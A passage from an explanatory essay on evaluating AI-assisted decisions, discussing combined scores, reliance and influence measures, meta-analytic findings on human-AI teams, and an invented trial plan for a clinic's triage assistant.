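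The accuracy gains are probably larger than a real system could achieve, because the program used information about whether the AI was right on each question and often withheld the AI's help when the AI was wrong. A clinic with that information would correct the advice instead of withholding it.

### One score for everything

The reward formula is a single combined score, and it shows both the appeal of such scores and the trouble with them. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two versions of a triage assistant, which advises nurses on how urgently each patient needs care. With version P, nurses see the advice at once. With version Q, they answer first. These results are invented:

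| | Version P | Version Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions with the assistant | 90% | 86% |
| Correct decisions without it, six months later | 70% | 80% |
| Score with λ = 0.2 | **86.0** | 84.8 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 80.0 | **83.0** |

P ranks higher if skill gets a fifth of the weight, but Q ranks higher if it gets half. The ranking changes when the weight on skill, λ, is 4/14, or about 0.29.

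Supporters of a combined score can argue that the clinic trades one outcome against another whichever version it buys, so it may as well state how much of one it would give up for the other. A score fixed in advance also stops a project team from reporting only the outcome that happened to improve. And software that chooses the type of help by itself, like the program in the exercise study, needs a single number to optimize.

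The objections seem stronger to anyone who has to act on the result. Today's patients benefit from accuracy, while the nurses and the patients who arrive during a system failure benefit from skill, and no formula can settle how much each group should count. Benk and Sokol argue that people must settle their goals before they can judge reliance, and the same applies to choosing weights. A combined score also lets a gain in one outcome offset a loss in another, so a version could score highest because of its accuracy even if nurses' overrides never reach the patient's record. Adding a seven-point control rating to a percentage also requires converting one into the other, which is a second weighting that readers may not notice.

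The clinic can avoid most of this by reporting the outcomes separately and using the score only to find where the ranking changes. Its managers then only have to agree whether λ is above or below 0.29, not on its exact value. They can set limits for outcomes that no gain elsewhere should offset. The clinic should be able to defend each limit, because a limit is also a kind of weighting. It gives an outcome no weight until the outcome reaches the limit, after which that outcome outweighs all the others.

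### High agreement, little influence

Some apparent successes come from measuring the wrong thing. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, with about 15,000 decisions by what they give as 330 clinicians (the numbers for the separate studies add up to 314). All four studies used the two-step procedure. The influence index is

Influence = agreement of final answers with the AI − agreement of first answers with the AI

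with both figures adjusted for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Odds of error before advice ÷ odds after | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |

A hospital that ranked these studies by agreement would put endoscopy first and X-rays third, but it would put X-rays first if it ranked them by influence or by the reduction in errors.

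The MRI study shows that agreement with an AI can be weak evidence of its influence. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If they made their mistakes independently on a yes-or-no question, they would agree in about 67% of cases even if the advice had no effect (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20). The observed agreement rate was only slightly higher, at 71%.

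The exact influence figures are less certain. The MRI index is zero overall but positive in every reported subgroup, from 0.03 to 0.18, which is hard to reconcile. The X-ray figures come from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The index also counts a move towards wrong advice as influence, so a clinic would want a high value only if errors fell too.

### Better than the nurse, or better than the AI?

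Whether an assistant seems successful also depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

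Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
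| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the loan example, in which overrides raised the score only where the officer was more likely than the AI to be right. But they did not test this explanation directly, and the studies' results varied widely.

They found no significant effect of showing explanations or the AI's confidence, but the type of task did matter. Human-AI combinations showed a loss on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and a gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, though the gain could be due to chance (g = 0.19).

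Combinations did worst on tasks where AI outperformed people, and AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks. But the meta-analysis covers only task performance, so it can't determine whether a clinic should remove the nurse. A clinic may keep a nurse in charge for legal reasons or because patients want someone they can appeal to. If so, it should state that reason and measure whether the nurse serves that purpose, instead of claiming that the nurse makes the advice more accurate.

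### When following bad advice is not a mistake

Suppose the clinic considers missing an urgent patient as bad as booking 19 unneeded appointments. By the threshold rule used for loans, a nurse should book a same-day appointment whenever the risk is above 5%, even if the assistant recommends routine care. A researcher who counted only correct answers would often record that booking as under-reliance, scoring the nurse by a rule nobody had told them.

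*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers may call behaviour flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best action. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might turn out to be true and how the researcher will score each result. They also need a way to turn what they see into a probability, such as a correct risk figure for each case or a set of past cases with their outcomes.

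Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 7 did so in every condition. Only 7 scored answers by the rule they used to reward participants.

This changes how to read some findings on over-reliance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, people without feedback followed an assistant that had always been wrong. They made wrong decisions, but it is much less clear that they reasoned badly, because they hadn't seen the assistant's record.

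Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants a scoring rule, even though real nurses never receive one, because nurses at work have goals of their own that a participant in an experiment may not share. If participants aren't given a goal, they will guess at one, and differences between their guesses will look like differences in skill. Without a stated goal, researchers can still study what people value and report that an assistant raised accuracy in a randomised experiment, but they can't conclude that the people without the assistant were biased.

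The clinic benefits mainly because it has to decide how many unneeded appointments it would accept to avoid one missed emergency before it can tell nurses how it will judge them. Many conflicts between outcomes persist because nobody has made this kind of decision.

### What a log can supply

Once the clinic has decided what counts as a good decision, it can calculate many of the measures from ordinary records. Lee proposes four families of measures, using a log that holds the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer, the time of each step and, eventually, the truth:

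- **Outcomes** include accuracy and avoidable error, the share of cases in which the person or the AI was right at first but the final answer was wrong.
- **Reliance and interaction** covers how people used the advice. The reliance slope is the share of right advice they accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept.
- **Safety and harm** includes right answers that became wrong after the advice, and high-risk cases in which a person avoided the AI's mistake. It also includes broken rules, such as a case that the nurse should have referred to a doctor but didn't.
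- **Learning and readiness** covers whether the other measures improve with practice, along with retention and transfer.

The two loan officers who both scored 77 have the same avoidable error under the first family, 16% (93 − 77). They differ under the second, where A's reliance slope is 15 points (90% − 75%) and B's is 30 points (85% − 55%). They also differ under the third, because A lost 8 right answers and B lost 4.

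Lee presents the scheme as a starting point, and at least one formula needs correcting. It defines the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A nurse who is right 80% of the time and honestly reports 80% confidence gets a gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same nurse would get a better score, 0.20, by always reporting 100%. Squaring each distance before averaging fixes this, because honest reporting then gives 0.16 and overclaiming still gives 0.20. Hullman and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules, which are measures like this one that give honest reporting the best average score.

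The log also leaves out much of what the measurement is meant to protect. It can show that a nurse entered an override, but not whether the nurse felt free to enter it or noticed that a patient had nobody to drive her to the hospital. It includes the nurse's first answer, given before seeing the advice, only if the software asks for one, and asking may change how nurses use the advice.

### A plan for the triage assistant

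Suppose a group of clinics wants to introduce the assistant. For each patient, it recommends same-day or routine care, and one of 40 nurses decides. The numbers below are invented, and the clinics would have to set their own before seeing any results.

For the first month, the assistant makes recommendations that nobody sees. The clinics measure how often the nurses and the assistant are right about the same patients, with separate results for children and adults. If the assistant is better for adults and the nurses are better for children, the nurses should know this before they start using it.

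All 40 nurses then work through old cases with known outcomes, some with planted errors in the advice and some with planted moral issues. The clinics tell them that one missed urgent patient counts as much as 19 unneeded appointments. After that, the clinics randomly choose 20 nurses to use the assistant for six months, while the other 20 work without it.

| Outcome | Measure | When | Is the log enough? | Limit |
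|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed urgent patients (main outcome)** | Share of urgent patients sent to routine care | Throughout | No, it needs hospital records | Must fall |
| Unneeded appointments | Share of non-urgent patients seen the same day | Throughout | No, it needs the later diagnosis | At most 4 points above the other group |
| Reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Monthly test cases | Yes, on test cases | At least 70% |
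| Trust calibration | Estimated minus actual accuracy, for children and for adults | Start, three and six months | No, ask the nurses | Within 10 points |
| Actual control | Overrides that reach the patient's record | Weekly test | Yes | All of them |
| Perceived control | Nurses' estimate of how many overrides took effect | Three and six months | No, ask the nurses | None, but investigate errors |
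| Ethical awareness | Planted issues that nurses raise unprompted | Start and six months | No, it needs open answers | At most 10 points below the other group |
| Skill | Correct decisions without the assistant | Start and six months | No, it needs a separate test | At most 10 points below the other group |

Missed urgent patients come first because triage exists to prevent them. The limit on unneeded appointments follows from the 19-to-1 rule. If each group of nurses sees 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are urgent, and the assistant cuts missed cases from 50 to 30, the 20 avoided misses are worth 380 unneeded appointments (20 × 19), or 4% of the 9,500 non-urgent patients. If the assistant prevents fewer misses, the limit should be lower.

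The trial has to be this large because missed urgent cases are rare. A fall from 10% to 6% of 500 urgent patients has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 7.4 points. With 2,000 patients in each group, the same fall could easily be due to chance. On the skill test, if each nurse answers 20 cases, each group gives 400 answers, and the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. The table sets the limit at 10 points because a limit of 3 would mostly catch noise. Differences between nurses make both results somewhat less certain than these figures.

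Missed patients are hard to find because someone whom a nurse wrongly sent to routine care may go to another hospital, while the clinic's log shows an ordinary closed case. Telephoning a random 500 of the roughly 9,000 routine patients would find only about three of the 50 missed ones, so the clinics need hospital records for everyone. The calls are still useful for checking how complete those records are. Lee suggests using disagreements or referrals as early signals until the true outcomes are known. These can prompt a closer look, but fewer disagreements may mean either that nurses have learned when the assistant is right or that they have stopped checking.

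The clinics should switch the assistant off at once if a single test override fails to reach the record, and keep it off until they have fixed the fault, however good the other figures are. They should also stop using it if nurses with the assistant miss clearly more of the urgent patients than nurses without it. If this happens only with children, they can stop using it just for children, even if the overall figure has improved. Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, and five checks at the usual 5% level raise the chance of at least one to about 14%. The clinics can accept that, since a needless pause would last a few weeks and a missed warning could lead to a patient's death.

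If unneeded appointments exceed their limit, the clinics should pause as well, because the extra patients take same-day places from people who need them. If reliance, trust calibration, skill or ethical awareness breaches its limit, the clinics should fix the problem before giving the assistant to more nurses, for example through regular shifts without it or a clearer record of its errors. Low satisfaction alone should not stop or delay the rollout, but the clinics should ask the nurses what is bothering them.
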